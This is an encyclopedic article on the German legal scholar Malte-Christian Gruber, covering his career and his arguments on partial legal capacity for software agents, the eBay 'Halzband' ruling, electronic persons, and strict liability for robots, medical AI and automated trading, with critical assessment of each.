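# Malte-Christian Gruber: career and work on nonhuman legal subjects

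## Career and intellectual background

Malte-Christian Gruber (born 1974) is a German legal scholar who holds the chair of civil law and legal philosophy at the University of Giessen. Since his doctorate in 2005, he has repeatedly asked what, apart from individual people, the law should treat as a bearer of rights or duties. His candidates are animals, ecosystems, machines, and people and machines acting together.

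A *legal subject* is anyone or anything that the law treats as a bearer of rights or duties. The ability to hold those rights and duties is called *legal capacity* (in German *Rechtsfähigkeit*). A haulage firm has it. The firm owns lorries, rents a depot and sues customers who fail to pay, even though nobody believes it can think or feel. It cannot sign a lease itself, so when its managing director signs one, the law treats the signature as the firm's own act and the firm owes the rent. Lawyers call that step *attribution* (*Zurechnung*).

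When one of the firm's drivers takes out a lorry with a navigation device and dispatch software that changes the route every few minutes, the driver and devices together produce a journey that none of them would have produced alone. They form a *human-thing association*, in the sense of the French sociologist Bruno Latour, but this association is not a legal subject. If the lorry hits a cyclist, a court looks for a person or a company to answer for the harm. Gruber's work starts from cases where that search becomes difficult.

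### Frankfurt

Gruber studied law and philosophy in Frankfurt and Mainz, completed the practical training that German lawyers need for admission, and went into practice in 2001. IxTheo's *Gruber, Malte-Christian 1974-*, a library authority record, lists him as a practising lawyer until 2010, so for years he did his research alongside legal work. The earliest article in his publication list, *Schriftenverzeichnis* (2025), is a 2001 piece, written with Tobias Geerling, on tax relief for gas-and-steam power stations. Two years later he wrote about the legal status of "biofacts", things that are part living being and part artefact.

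He received his doctorate in Frankfurt in 2005 with a thesis on legal protection for nonhuman life. In 2006 he became a research fellow at the Frankfurt institute for employment, commercial and civil law. In 2010 he became an *Akademischer Rat*, a fixed-term post roughly equal to an assistant professorship.

Gruber then completed his habilitation, the qualification that German-speaking universities have traditionally expected of future professors. Candidates write a second large monograph after the doctorate, and a faculty that accepts it grants them the right to teach specific subjects. Gruber wrote his on the law of biological information. His own list dates the thesis 2013, while IxTheo dates the habilitation 2014; most likely he finished the text in 2013 and the faculty completed the procedure in 2014. The faculty licensed him to teach civil law, information and media law, technology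 law and legal theory. He temporarily filled vacant professorships in Bremen and Frankfurt before he obtained his own chair.

Gruber also acquired a theoretical vocabulary in Frankfurt, part of it from Rudolf Wiethölter (1929–2024), whose critical legal theory he set out in a memorial essay in *Law & Critique* (Olson, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025). In the 1960s Wiethölter criticised a technique that every law student learns. A jurist translates a messy quarrel into legal categories, and can choose them so that the result he wants seems to follow by itself. Gruber grants that this technique helps courts decide conflicts that looked insoluble. It does damage when the jurist gives no actual reason for the result and presents it as a command of natural law or of "the nature of the thing". Wiethölter called such results pseudo-judgements.

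Wiethölter was equally critical of what he called the "jurist as such", who leaves ethical and political reflection to the authorities and claims only to administer the rules. Such a jurist is useful to anyone in power. He argued that people must take responsibility for their law and cannot hand it over to God or to eternal ideas. Gruber applies this argument to the present in a polemical tone, accusing apolitical lawyers of easing the way for autocrats and technology magnates. He wants to politicise law again, though not in a party-political sense. For instance, he thinks lawyers should refuse to use phrases such as "waves of refugees" when drafting. The obvious difficulty is how a court can keep this kind of politics separate from party politics.

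Wiethölter's critique bears directly on the question of legal subjects. If "person" and "thing" are translations that jurists choose, then jurists must justify the choice, and asserting that "a river is simply not a person" does not justify it.

Gunther Teubner reached the same conclusion through sociology. He built on Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998), who held that a society consists of communications, not human beings. On this view, a company can be a person just as a human being can, because a person is a kind of address, a name to which others send messages, attach expectations and attribute replies.

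In "Rights of Non-Humans?", a 2006 article in the *Journal of Law and Society*, Teubner used the idea to explain why law might treat electronic agents and animals as actors. He argues that people who treat a thing as an object predict its behaviour from its causes. When the thing is too opaque for that, they can suppose instead that it chooses its actions based on what they do, just as they choose theirs based on what it does. Luhmann called this situation double contingency. For Teubner, to personify something is to switch from predicting it to dealing with it as a counterpart, which people can do without first settling whether it has a mind.

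Luhmann had reserved action for humans and for social systems such as organisations. Teubner saw no compelling reason for this limit. He adopted Latour's idea of nonhuman actors but rejected his picture of a single collective that admits them all, because a program might count as an actor in trade and nowhere else. Teubner also distinguished animals from software. In his view, animal rights protect animals from human society, whereas legal status for electronic agents creates new centres of action from which society may need protection.

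This explains how law can personify nearly anything, but not when it should. A sceptic could accept this explanation and still prefer to attribute whatever a program does to the person who runs it, much as the law attributes a director's signature to the firm.

Gruber contributed an essay, "Lebenswerk", to the volume that colleagues published for Teubner's 65th birthday in 2009, and he thanked Teubner for comments on a paper. In 2025 he wrote an obituary of Wiethölter for the *Juristenzeitung*, a leading German law journal, in addition to the memorial essay.

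He has also co-edited several books. He edited *Autonome Automaten* ("Autonomous automata", 2014), a volume on artificial bodies and artificial agents, with Sascha Ziemann and the legal philosopher Jochen Bung, now in Hamburg. In his own chapter, he asks what reasons there are against giving machines rights. He had previously edited a book on fatherhood with Ziemann in 2009 and one on plagiarism with Bung and Sebastian Kühn in 2011.

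### Lucerne

In spring 2017 Gruber became full professor of legal philosophy and commercial law at the University of Lucerne, with a particular focus on intellectual property and the law of new technologies. The university described his interests as the intersections of legal philosophy with the theory of private law and of technology law with the social study of science, as well as information law and bioethics.

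His best-documented teaching there is a master's course, "Critical Legal Tech", which began in autumn 2018. "Legal tech" is the trade name for software that does or supports legal work. Spirig and Zihlmann (2019), two graduates who had taken the course, interviewed him about it in *Critical Legal Tech an der Universität Luzern*. He told them that the subject had suddenly become fashionable in law teaching in 2016–17 and that colleagues wanted a lecture on it quickly. Gruber was suspicious because he thought some people were building careers on lawyers' fear of the future, so he designed the course to separate what was new from what was hype.

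It opens with the legal informatics of the early 1970s, when jurists were already debating the "law computer". It then covers the topics that Gruber considered new: applications of AI, blockchain, digital agents and automated online dispute resolution. It ends with the question of what lawyers' work will require of them.

Gruber's main argument in the interview is that if legal decisions really followed formally from the rules, there would be no objection to handing them to an AI system that works faster and better. Lawyers who describe their work that way are therefore arguing for their own replacement. In his view, the description omits the ability to perceive the social conflict behind the file. This is Wiethölter's complaint about pseudo-judgements, applied to AI. The argument gives lawyers a reason to stop seeing their work as formal rule-following, but it doesn't show that a machine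 must lack the ability to perceive social conflict, and Gruber gives no reason in the interview to think so.

He also gave a more sociological explanation for lawyers' nervousness. He said jurists are trained to refuse to learn. When an event violates a norm, they keep the norm and call the event unlawful, and they change the norm only when every other part of society insists. This is Luhmann's account of what norms are. The only evidence of the course's effect is the impressions of people who were there. Gruber found the discussion livelier than in his philosophy classes, and Zihlmann said she left somewhat reassured that the world still needs lawyers.

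In the same years Gruber worked on two studies for TA-SWISS, the Swiss foundation that assesses the consequences of new technologies. He was one of twelve authors of an interdisciplinary assessment of genome editing, the targeted alteration of DNA (2019), and one of ten authors of an assessment of new uses of DNA analysis (2020). Vagias Karavas co-wrote the 2020 study and later edited a journal issue with Gruber on the constitutions of society (2024). Zaira Zihlmann, who had interviewed Gruber, later wrote with him about digital twins, which are computer models of a particular patient's body, and who should have access to the data in them.

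### Giessen

Gruber holds a chair at Giessen, although many descriptions still place him in Lucerne. The legal scholar Marietta Auer held the chair from 2013 to 2020 (Auer, *Curriculum Vitae*). In April 2022 the university's newspaper reported that the university had offered it to Lorenz Kähler of Bremen (uniforum, 2022), so Gruber probably arrived later. He gave his inaugural lecture on 26 January 2024, and a month later he announced a seminar as holder of the chair (Gruber, 2024, *Rechtsphilosophie in der Kritik*). He was still announcing seminars in March 2026, when he put Wiethölter and Teubner on the reading list (Gruber, 2026, *Recht und Kritik*). The 2024 reading list also includes an opposing view, an article in which the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio asks whether law is about to lose the human person as its subject.

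Gruber's closest co-author in his Giessen years has been Jann Maatz. They have written about nonhuman subjects of attribution and, with Zihlmann, about data bodies. They have also written three entries for a legal commentary on AI, covering human-machine systems, the "e-person", and attribution and responsibility.

Bohn, Kreutzer and Novian (2026) published the inaugural lecture in *Neues Denken und neue Technologie*. Its title, "An den Hebeln der biosozialen Bewegung" ("At the levers of the biosocial movement"), alludes to Rudolf von Jhering, a jurist who taught in Giessen from 1852 to 1868. Jhering described law as a social mechanics with four levers that move people to serve common ends: reward, coercion, a sense of duty and self-denial. Gruber worries that these levers no longer work. Emission certificates are meant to reward clean conduct, but they lose their purpose once a market in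 greenwashing develops around them. Compensation also fails, because under German civil law the wrongdoer must first of all restore the earlier state of things, which is impossible with a climate.

Gruber returns to cybernetics, the twentieth-century science of steering that described organisms, machines and societies with one set of concepts. He takes the example of ship navigation from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, in which crew and instruments find the course together and no one person does all the thinking. He also adopts the view of Latour and the sociologist Andrew Pickering that human aims themselves take shape in dealings with things. He concludes that the law should stop deriving every right from an isolated human individual. He draws on Teubner's view that whether law can make an addressee a legal person does not depend on what the addressee is made of.

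The conclusion does not follow from the ship example. Courts have always known that a captain depends on instruments, but they still hold the captain or the shipowner liable because somebody has to pay. Gruber needs cases where singling out one individual works badly, and he offers three.

Gruber disagrees with the usual picture of copyright suits against makers of generative AI, such as the *New York Times*'s action against OpenAI and Microsoft, as a conflict between individual artists and a public that profits from the technology. He thinks this picture is wrong because artists also recombine what others made before them. He would like procedures that let the people whose works serve as training data help set the terms of use. Damages claims would pressure the companies to negotiate.

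Another is the digital twin. The European Commission launched an initiative for virtual human twins in December 2023, and Gruber considers whether such a twin might hold its own rights against interference with its data. He concedes that these rights would in the end only stand in for the patient's. Lawmakers could strengthen the patient's rights instead, but Gruber answers that a twin with legal status would also serve as a forum where patients, clinics, insurers and technology firms could bargain over access to the data. That is an advantage over leaving each patient to negotiate alone, though a trustee or a patients' association might provide it too.

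The remaining case is the Mar Menor, a Spanish lagoon that parliament made a legal person in 2022.

Gruber closes the lecture with a plea for an ethics of care that is sensitive to suffering. This fits awkwardly with Teubner's premise, because suffering depends on what the addressee is like, and a lagoon or a data model presumably does not suffer. The two ideas are compatible if Teubner's theory determines whom the law can admit and the ethics of care helps determine whom it should admit, but then the argument depends mostly on the ethics.

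## An eBay account and software agents: extended and partial legal subjects

Gruber developed his position on machines from two everyday cases, an eBay account and a program that buys things for its user. He published the argument in German in 2012. In an English abstract, *Legal Entity in Electronic Commerce* (2012), he wrote that people and computer systems act together so closely online that courts can hardly identify the human who acted, and that some of the systems seem to act by themselves. A full translation came out as a working paper in 2014 and as a book chapter in 2016.

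### Legal capacity in stages

In the working paper *Legal Subjects and Partial Legal Subjects in Electronic Commerce* (2014), Gruber starts from a 1909 book on legal capacity by the Austrian jurist Eugen Ehrlich. Ehrlich doubted that anyone could define legal capacity in a few words, because countless generations had each shaped it. People also did not acquire it all at once. At various times the law withheld political, family or property rights from some people.

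Gruber takes two elements from Ehrlich's deliberately vague definition. One is the ability to enter into legal relations, for instance to buy, owe or sue. This requires somebody to whom the law can attribute acts. Gruber finds the decisive step in Kant's definition of a person as a subject whose actions can be imputed to him. Kant meant human beings, and he thought that only a free being could be the author of its deeds. Gruber drops the requirement of freedom and reasons that if attribution makes someone a person, the law need not limit persons to humans. The other element is the enjoyment of legal protection, which includes dignity. Gruber is far more reluctant to extend this protection to nonhumans.

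Both elements come in degrees. German lawyers speak of *partial legal capacity* (*Teilrechtsfähigkeit*) when an entity can hold only certain rights and duties or perform only certain acts. An entity with its own partial capacity is a *partial legal subject*. A child conceived but not yet born can already inherit, and tort law protects its health. Partnerships had their own identity and address in business life long before the Civil Code defined partnerships with legal capacity in 2000. The courts have also granted partial legal capacity to the association of apartment owners in a building.

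These precedents show that lawmakers and courts can grant partial legal capacity. They are less helpful on machines, because each concerns human beings (a future child, business partners, apartment owners). A foundation would be a closer precedent, since it has assets and a purpose but no members, though people still have to run it.

### The "Halzband" case

Gruber's main case is "Halzband", named after a seller's misspelling of the German word for necklace. A man kept his eBay login data in a desk that his wife could also use. She offered a "Cartier style" necklace through his account with a minimum bid of 30 euros, and he then faced claims for infringing intellectual property and for unfair competition.

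German courts often deal with people in his position through *Störerhaftung*, liability for interference. Someone who contributes to an infringement by neglecting a reasonable duty to check may have to stop it, but does not count as the infringer. In 2009 the Federal Court of Justice (*Bundesgerichtshof*) went further. According to the lawyer Timo Schutt's summary in *Haftung des Inhabers eines eBay-Accounts*, the law treats account holders who fail to secure their login data as if they had acted themselves, because their carelessness can leave others unable to tell who acted under the account and whom they can sue.

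Gruber finds several weaknesses in this reasoning. A buyer has to know who the other party is, because otherwise there is no contract. A trademark owner who wants to know whom to sue has a different interest, a general one in law enforcement. When the husband left his password in the desk, nobody's trademark was in danger yet, so it is hard to say that he breached a duty towards a trademark owner. The court also imposes the liability even when everyone knows who really acted. It relies on eBay accounts to identify people, although anyone can open one under a false name.

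Gruber thinks the closest existing rule makes business owners liable for infringements by their employees. Owners may divide up work for profit, but they may not use the division to avoid responsibility. That rule covers only acts connected with the business, so Gruber reads the necklace ruling as a sign of a deeper change. The husband is liable because someone acted in a technical area that the court assigns to his identity. He and the account form an *extended legal subject*, Gruber's term for a person together with a technical device whose effects the law treats as that person's own. The account itself has no rights or duties.

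Gruber would reserve this concept for cases where nobody can plausibly separate the human's responsibility from the device's. He doubts that the husband and his account meet this condition, because third parties can easily intervene. His main example therefore fits the concept only under an assumption that the court made and he questions.

The ruling can also be read more simply, as applying a broad form of negligence. The court held the husband liable for what his careless storage of the password allowed, and it presumably would not have held him liable if a hacker had cracked a well-kept password. Gruber objects that no particular right was at risk when the husband was careless, but the law often imposes duties before there is an identifiable victim, such as a gun owner's duty to keep the gun locked up.

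Gruber would prefer a general rule that attributes a defined part of a computer system to its user in advance, within narrower limits than in the necklace case and regardless of whether the user had been careless. Users would then know their risk and could tighten security, set money aside or take out insurance.

In 2010 the court refused to extend its rule to copyright infringement over a Wi-Fi connection, because an IP address does not identify a person as an eBay account does. The Bundesgerichtshof's *Vertragliche Haftung für unbefugte Nutzung eines eBay-Mitgliedskontos* (2011) concerned a contract claim. While a woman was staying with her mother, her fiancé used her eBay account to offer the complete furnishings of a bar, starting at one euro. A bidder who had offered up to 1,000 euros was leading when the listing disappeared. He valued the furnishings at 33,820 euros and sued the woman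 for the difference.

The bidder lost. The court applied the rules on representation by analogy, so the woman would have owed the furnishings only if she had authorised the sale, approved it afterwards, knowingly tolerated such dealings or negligently let the bidder believe that she approved of them. Leaving her login data unsecured was not enough. The court reasoned that tort law puts the protection of rights such as copyright above the interests of the person who causes the harm, whereas in contract the Civil Code places the risk that a supposed representative lacks authority on whoever deals with them.

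The Bundesgerichtshof (2012) also held that breaching a duty of care under competition law does not by itself make someone the perpetrator of a copyright or trademark infringement. Gruber sees the Wi-Fi and contract rulings as further examples of the case-by-case balancing that makes liability hard to predict. These rulings also leave his concept of an extended legal subject with little support in the case law.

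### Software agents as representatives

A *software agent* is a program that acts for a user, for example by concluding contracts, without a human deciding on each act. Gruber thinks that such agents are too independent to be part of their users. An eBay account does nothing until somebody logs in, whereas an agent acts on its own and may obstruct its user's aims. If the law kept attributing everything to the user, the demands on a single human being would keep growing. Gruber suggests that lawyers look instead at the rules for independent people who act for others.

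Those rules are in sections 164 and following of the Civil Code. A representative makes a declaration of his own in someone else's name, and that person becomes a party to the contract if the representative had authority. To apply this to software agents, the law would have to give them only one part of legal capacity, the ability to make binding declarations for someone else. It could also let them own assets, so that creditors have something to claim. Gruber names compulsory insurance as an alternative.

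Many lawyers reject the idea that a program can represent someone, because only a legal subject can do that and a program is not one. Gruber, drawing on Ehrlich, replies that they wrongly assume there is a single legal capacity, which an entity has completely or not at all. The unborn child is a counterexample, because it has legal capacity in some respects only. This refutes the charge that the idea is incoherent, but it does not show that the Civil Code already gives programs the capacity to represent others, and a court would still need a reason to create it.

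Forster and Rieder (2021), in *Roboter als Rechtssubjekte*, think that letting programs conclude contracts without making them legal subjects at all would conflict with the system of the Code. Roman law could separate the ability to act from the ability to hold rights, but the Code presupposes that anyone who concludes transactions has legal capacity.

For example, a café owner authorises a software agent to spend up to 10,000 euros on an espresso machine. The agent orders one for 14,000 euros from a dealer who does not know about the limit. The café owner refuses to pay, and the dealer can sell the machine elsewhere for only 11,000 euros, a loss of 3,000 euros.

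If the agent is a tool, the order counts as the café owner's own declaration and she owes 14,000 euros, regardless of the limit. She might be able to rescind the contract for mistake, but then she would have to compensate the dealer for relying on it.

If the agent is part of her as an extended legal subject, she again owes 14,000 euros, because the law attributes to her whatever happens in that part of her system. A court does not need to ask what she intended or how well she supervised the program.

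If the agent is a representative, it has exceeded its authority. The order does not bind the café owner unless she approves it or has let the dealer believe that she accepts such orders. If she is not bound, the dealer has to claim against the agent. Under section 179 of the Code, a representative without authority must perform the contract or pay damages. A representative who did not know that he lacked authority owes only what the other side lost by relying on him. A program that owns nothing cannot pay either sum, a gap that Forster and Rieder point out. If the agent has 5,000 euros of its own, the dealer can recover the 3,000.

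Representation alone therefore moves the risk from the person who uses an agent to the person who deals with it. Giving the agent assets moves the risk back, up to the amount paid in. The user will usually provide this money, so lawmakers could just as well make the user liable up to the same amount. Insurance does not require a new legal subject either. Car owners must insure their cars, although cars are not legal subjects.

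### Three statuses, a "halfway" status and electronic persons

Gruber took the idea of agents as representatives partly from Teubner's 2006 article. In 2018 Teubner developed a larger scheme, which he summarised in *Digital Personhood*. It matches three risks with three legal statuses:

- **Autonomy risk:** an agent makes decisions that nobody can predict. It would become a representative with limited legal personhood, and the company using it would answer for the agent's errors.
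- **Association risk:** people and programs cooperate so closely that nobody can separate their contributions. The human-machine association itself would become the party to the contract.
- **Network risk:** many programs interact, and nobody can identify who did what. The law would group them in a risk pool, which would be liable for the damage.

Gruber's partial legal subject corresponds to Teubner's representative. His extended legal subject resembles Teubner's human-machine association, except that a human being remains at its centre and has to pay. Gruber has no category that corresponds to Teubner's risk pool. In the café example, Teubner's scheme would probably make the owner compensate the dealer for the agent's error even though the order did not bind her. The agent would then hardly need assets. Its legal status would still help the dealer, who would not have to prove that a human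 had made a mistake.

In *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems* (2019), Schirmer argued for a "halfway" status very close to Gruber's. Schirmer warns of a "humanization trap". Lawyers presume that a person has all rights unless someone justifies an exception, so if robots had full legal personality, lawyers would have to explain why a robot should not have worker protection or constitutional rights. Under partial legal capacity, whoever wants to add a right must show that the system's function requires it. Schirmer describes today's autonomous systems as "sophisticated servants", which need to be able to conclude contracts for their masters but need little else. Schirmer also favors partial legal capacity because it gains time.

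This is a good reason to prefer Gruber's modest version to full personality, though a limited status may not stay limited. The rulings Gruber lists show that German courts first gave partnerships limited capacity and then kept adding to it. But the trap may be less dangerous than Schirmer thinks, since a limited company is a full legal person and nobody claims workers' rights such as paid holidays for it.

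The fiercest dispute has been about the *electronic person*, a status under which an AI system would itself hold rights, duties or assets. The European Parliament suggested it in 2017 for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. Forster and Rieder reject full legal capacity, which would raise the question of whether robots may marry or inherit. They regard a special company form, the "E-GmbH", as a detour that adds problems of company law. They favour a third category beside natural and legal persons, with only the rights and duties that dealings with robots require. But they report the practical objections that victims may be unable to locate the AI system that harmed them, even with a register, and that a liability fund can become insolvent.

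Critics also suspect that electronic persons would serve the people behind them. In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026) recounts a warning by the American law professor Lynn LoPucki that entities run by algorithms would make it easier to evade responsibility. A trader could give an agent 500 euros, keep the profits and leave creditors with the losses. Brensing, an independent researcher with a project on AI rights, would put every AI-run company under a human-controlled holding company that is ultimately liable. This meets the objection, but only because humans end up paying, and it relies mostly on ordinary company law.

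### AI agents in current law

German law has not adopted Gruber's view. Hawighorst (2026) lists him among the early supporters of legal status for AI but considers it beyond doubt that AI systems are currently legal objects. The study, *Rechtssubjektivität für Künstliche Intelligenz*, covers case law and literature up to July 2025.

Lawyers therefore have to explain how a contract that an agent concludes can bind its user. They may treat the declaration as the user's own, or the agent as a messenger. But a messenger delivers a declaration that someone else has finished, and no such declaration exists when the agent chooses the goods and the price. Other lawyers compare the user to someone who signs a blank form and lets another person fill it in. Hawighorst also examines representation and liability for a misleading appearance of authority. The conference volume *AI-Contracting* (2026) still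 leaves open how far the existing rules fit contracts that AI systems conclude.

Software agents are now common enough for law firms to advise on them. Schreiber and Espildora Schaepe (2026) describe systems that monitor a company's inventory, compare prices and trigger orders, and others that handle the whole purchase for both buyer and seller. Gruber foresaw this independence, but he pictured one agent with one principal. Today a single AI model can serve thousands of users through software from several suppliers, and it is unclear which part would be the representative or own the 5,000 euros. Lawmakers would first have to define the agent, perhaps as a registered account with its own deposit. Where the buyer's and seller's agents produce an error together, Teubner's risk pool looks more suitable.

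Reformers have meanwhile tried to keep the user in control. The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*, a 2025 proposal without the force of law, covers AI systems that conclude contracts for consumers. One of its drafters, Marie Jull Sørensen, explained in the institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* that suppliers must ask consumers to confirm a contract, give them a chance to object, or let them opt out entirely. Another rule limits how far the law attributes the assistant's actions to the consumer.

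A confirmation step would have stopped the 14,000-euro order before it bound anyone, without creating a new legal subject. But the café owner could not rely on these rules, because she is buying for her business. The institute is now also planning standard contract terms for business deals. Its project description, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*, refers to a 2024 United Nations model law as a general framework for attributing automated contracts.

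### Capacity without dignity

Gruber distinguishes sharply between the capacity to conclude contracts and the protection of a being for its own sake. A software agent with partial legal capacity has no dignity and no basic rights, even if it one day behaves as intelligently as a human being. To gain them, artificial beings would have to become members of human society. Such a being would need to have a mental and a bodily identity, strive for recognition or at least attention, and be capable of some mutual understanding with people. People would also have to perceive it as similar to themselves. Gruber compares this admission to a second birth, both moral and legal.

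These conditions rest on the claim that thinking is possible only in a living body. Gruber argues that somebody else puts a program's thoughts into it, whereas a thinking being's thoughts get their meaning from its own life and bodily experience. He also cites neuroscientists who found that people use their motor system to perceive what others are doing.

His opponents here are functionalists, who define a mental state by what causes it, how it interacts with other states and what behaviour it produces. Pain, for example, is the state that injury causes and that makes a creature try to get away. On this view, any material with the right organisation could have a mind. Gruber cites the American philosophers Hilary Putnam and Ned Block for such ideas, although Block is also well known for arguing that functionalism cannot explain conscious experience.

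Gruber does not refute the functionalists. The neuroscience describes how human brains understand actions but does not rule out that other systems could do it differently. His point about programming is weaker now, because today's AI systems acquire their contents in training instead of having engineers write them line by line. He could reply that training is not a life, but then the condition for thinking would be a history of one's own, which a robot with sensors could have without any living tissue.

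Whether Gruber is right that thinking needs a living body also depends on what "thinking" means. Hawighorst observes that AI systems now solve complex problems and make decisions without human guidance. If that counts as thinking, Gruber is wrong. If he means conscious thinking, the question is still open. Brensing leaves it open too. Researchers have reported metacognition in bees and a theory of mind in ravens, so Brensing cautiously concludes that such abilities occur in very different kinds of brain and can't be ruled out in advance for artificial systems. This is little evidence against Gruber's claim, since bees and ravens also have living bodies.

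At the end of the paper, Gruber relaxes his condition. He can imagine that in the distant future people will regard a humanoid robot as a living being because they sympathise with it and see in it feelings and vulnerabilities like their own. How people perceive the robot would then matter instead of what it is made of. This agrees with his view that the law attributes status, but it makes dignity depend on sympathy, which people readily feel for appealing machines and have often denied to other people.

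## Robots, medical AI and climate damage: who is liable

Gruber started with contracts, which are relatively easy because a buyer and a seller have at least chosen to deal with each other. Accidents are harder because the victim made no such choice and, when many people and networked machines contributed, may also be unable to show that any one of them did something wrong.

Suppose a delivery robot swerves around a pram and knocks down a pedestrian, whose broken wrist costs her 8,000 euros. The company that runs the robot serviced it on time and followed the manual. Under fault liability, the general rule of German tort law, she bears the loss herself unless somebody acted carelessly. Under *strict liability* (*Gefährdungshaftung*), the company pays, however careful it was, because it runs a source of danger.

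In *Verantwortungslose Maschinen?*, Ranisch and Haltaufderheide use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody can attribute a technology's effects to an actor, for instance because a machine determined the decision. Gruber has proposed ways to close such gaps since 2013.

### Strict liability for robots

In *Gefährdungshaftung für informationstechnologische Risiken* (2013), an article for the law journal *Kritische Justiz*, Gruber examines human-thing associations, whose behaviour even the manufacturer cannot fully predict, and sets aside "machine rights" for humanoid robots as a fantasy of the future. His reason is that engineers were not trying to build artificial individuals. The surgical robots of the time were remote-controlled assistants, and self-driving cars and household robots needed other systems around them.

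Gruber's model is railway liability. Under the fault principle, passengers and industrial workers bore the losses from accidents with steam power while the operators kept the profits. An 1871 statute changed this for railways, and lawmakers later wrote similar rules for cars, aircraft and nuclear power. In each case society permits a useful but dangerous technology, and the operator guarantees compensation in return. The guarantee covers death, injury and damage to property but not purely financial loss. It often has exceptions for force majeure and a maximum sum that makes the risk easier to insure.

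Gruber thinks these statutes base liability on the operation of a machine and no longer on anyone's conduct. He explains this with Latour's theory that things make people act, and with Pickering's image of a "dance of agency" between humans and machines. But he concedes that a legal person must pay in the end. These ideas are arguably unnecessary here, since railway liability worked for more than a century without them.

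Gruber did not think product liability was sufficient. It requires a defect, which is hard to define in a machine meant to adapt to unpredictable surroundings. The manufacturer could also escape liability if nobody could have detected the defect when the product came onto the market. A negligence claim fails if the manufacturer proves that it took due care.

Gruber expected courts to invent more and more supervisory duties for operators, including some that nobody can fulfil. He had seen this in the cases on eBay accounts and calls it "crypto" strict liability, because judges impose strict liability but describe it as negligence. *Vermittler, Störer, Rechtsverletzer* (2014) discusses the same problem with Wi-Fi connections and file-sharing platforms, whose operators face claims because the people who misused them usually remain unknown.

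He drafts a replacement rule that makes the manufacturer and the operator jointly liable if the operation of a robot kills or injures someone or damages property. The pedestrian can claim her 8,000 euros from either of them without proving a defect or carelessness. The two then split the payment in proportions set by the statute.

Gruber gives no figures, but if the normal split were half each, a manufacturer that proved the robot had no defect and matched the state of the art might pay only a quarter, or 2,000 euros. Its share would never fall to zero, because Gruber wants manufacturers to bear a minimum share of the risks that nobody could foresee.

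Gruber would write separate statutes for household robots, traffic, care and surgery. A single general clause on the French model would leave the difficult choices to judges, so companies could not know their risk in advance.

The justification comes from Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger. The company that decides to use the robot takes a risk, while the pedestrian, who had no part in the decision, faces a danger. Even if the company has calculated the odds perfectly, that gives her no reason to accept them. Gruber thinks the public will trust new machines only if those who decide to use them guarantee compensation.

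This rule complements partial legal capacity. Gruber calls a robot with its own assets a "somewhat bold" further step in the same direction, and the extended legal subject another. All of them set in advance who pays and up to what limit. People who were careless also remain liable for their fault. In practice, though, joint liability makes the robot's own legal capacity largely unnecessary, because the pedestrian can already claim from two debtors.

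Marietta Auer, Gruber's predecessor in Giessen, attacked the whole approach in *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten* (2019), a reply to Teubner. She points out that product liability applies whatever legal form the manufacturer has, and that being liable does not turn a group of producers into a new legal person, so collective responsibility needs no new legal status. This is a strong argument against giving robots legal capacity, but it does not affect Gruber's case for joint liability, since manufacturers and operators are ordinary legal persons.

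Her other argument, that compensation is the exception in private law, does affect his rule. Most accidental losses stay with the person who suffers them. This is deliberate, because people could hardly act if they had to pay for every misfortune they contributed to. An uncompensated loss involving software is therefore not by itself a reason to make anyone pay.

Gruber's distinction between risk and danger is a fair answer for the pedestrian, who doesn't benefit from the robot, but a weaker one for a customer who ordered the delivery. Auer also expects courts to develop more objective duties of care for those who program and use such systems, which she considers a sensible solution. Gruber would see this as more crypto-strict liability. They may disagree less about who should pay than about whether judges or lawmakers should decide.

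### A missed tumour

In 2023 Gruber published an article on human-machine relationships in "deep medicine" that uses medical AI systems as the example for new models of liability. He had already envisaged a separate statute for medicine in his 2013 proposal.

Suppose a hospital uses a program that marks suspicious spots on lung scans. The manufacturer trained the program, the hospital set its sensitivity, and a radiologist reviews every scan alongside the program's marks. The program fails to mark one patient's tumour, and the radiologist overlooks it too. Half a year later the patient needs a much bigger operation, and her additional loss is 60,000 euros.

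The radiologist is liable if a careful colleague would have seen the tumour or distrusted the program. The hospital is liable for its staff's negligence and for bad organisation, for example if nobody taught the radiologist what the program tends to miss. The manufacturer is liable if the program was defective.

One missed tumour may not make a program defective. *Außervertragliche Haftung für fremde Autonomie* (Mayrhofer, 2023) considers comparing a system with both humans and competing systems. Suppose the program misses three tumours in a hundred and radiologists working alone miss six. If no competing program does better, a court might well find no defect. The patient would then have no claim, because everyone would have done their job properly.

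Under Gruber's 2013 rule, the hospital and the manufacturer would owe her the 60,000 euros together. She would not have to find out why the program missed the tumour. If the statute set the manufacturer's minimum share at a quarter, the manufacturer would ultimately pay 15,000 euros and the hospital 45,000. The radiologist would owe nothing unless at fault. Lawmakers would have to extend the rule to software that only gives advice, because the 2013 draft refers to robots.

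But the robot hit a healthy pedestrian, whereas the program failed to detect a tumour the patient already had. To decide whether the program's operation caused the patient's loss, a court must first decide what the program should have found. That requires the standard of performance that strict liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

If the hospital were liable for every tumour missed with the program, it would pay for all three misses in a hundred. Without the program it would miss six, but pay only for those caused by carelessness. It might therefore save money by switching off the safer tool. For medicine, this seems a better argument against Gruber's rule than any doubt about legal subjects. Lawmakers could avoid the problem with a compensation fund that covers serious diagnostic errors whether or not a machine was involved. Such a fund needs no new legal subject either, though someone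 would still have to define a diagnostic error.

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive will close part of the gap by treating software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the earlier rules, which in Germany are in the Product Liability Act of 1989. Under the directive, manufacturers will also be liable for defects that later updates cause, and courts may presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules address Gruber's complaints about proof and about machines that change after sale. But liability still requires a defect, so the directive does not help the patient if the program was as safe as people could expect. Manufacturers can also still use the defence that a defect was undetectable,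 unless a member state removes it, and the directive does not make the hospital liable merely for using the program.

### Automated trading

Gruber's "Flashmobs, Flashboys und Flashbacks" (2013/14) deals with automated trading and how the law constructs new responsibilities. Trading programs react to one another's orders within fractions of a second, so a price can collapse even though each program worked as its owner intended. This is close to what Teubner later called network risk.

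Gruber later cited his work on trading and on internet liability for the concept of "hybrid risk associations", which are networks and intermediaries that become liable because they can effectively prevent damage or help to prevent it. By this reasoning, anyone who could have interrupted the trading, such as the exchange, might be liable even if they did not start the collapse.

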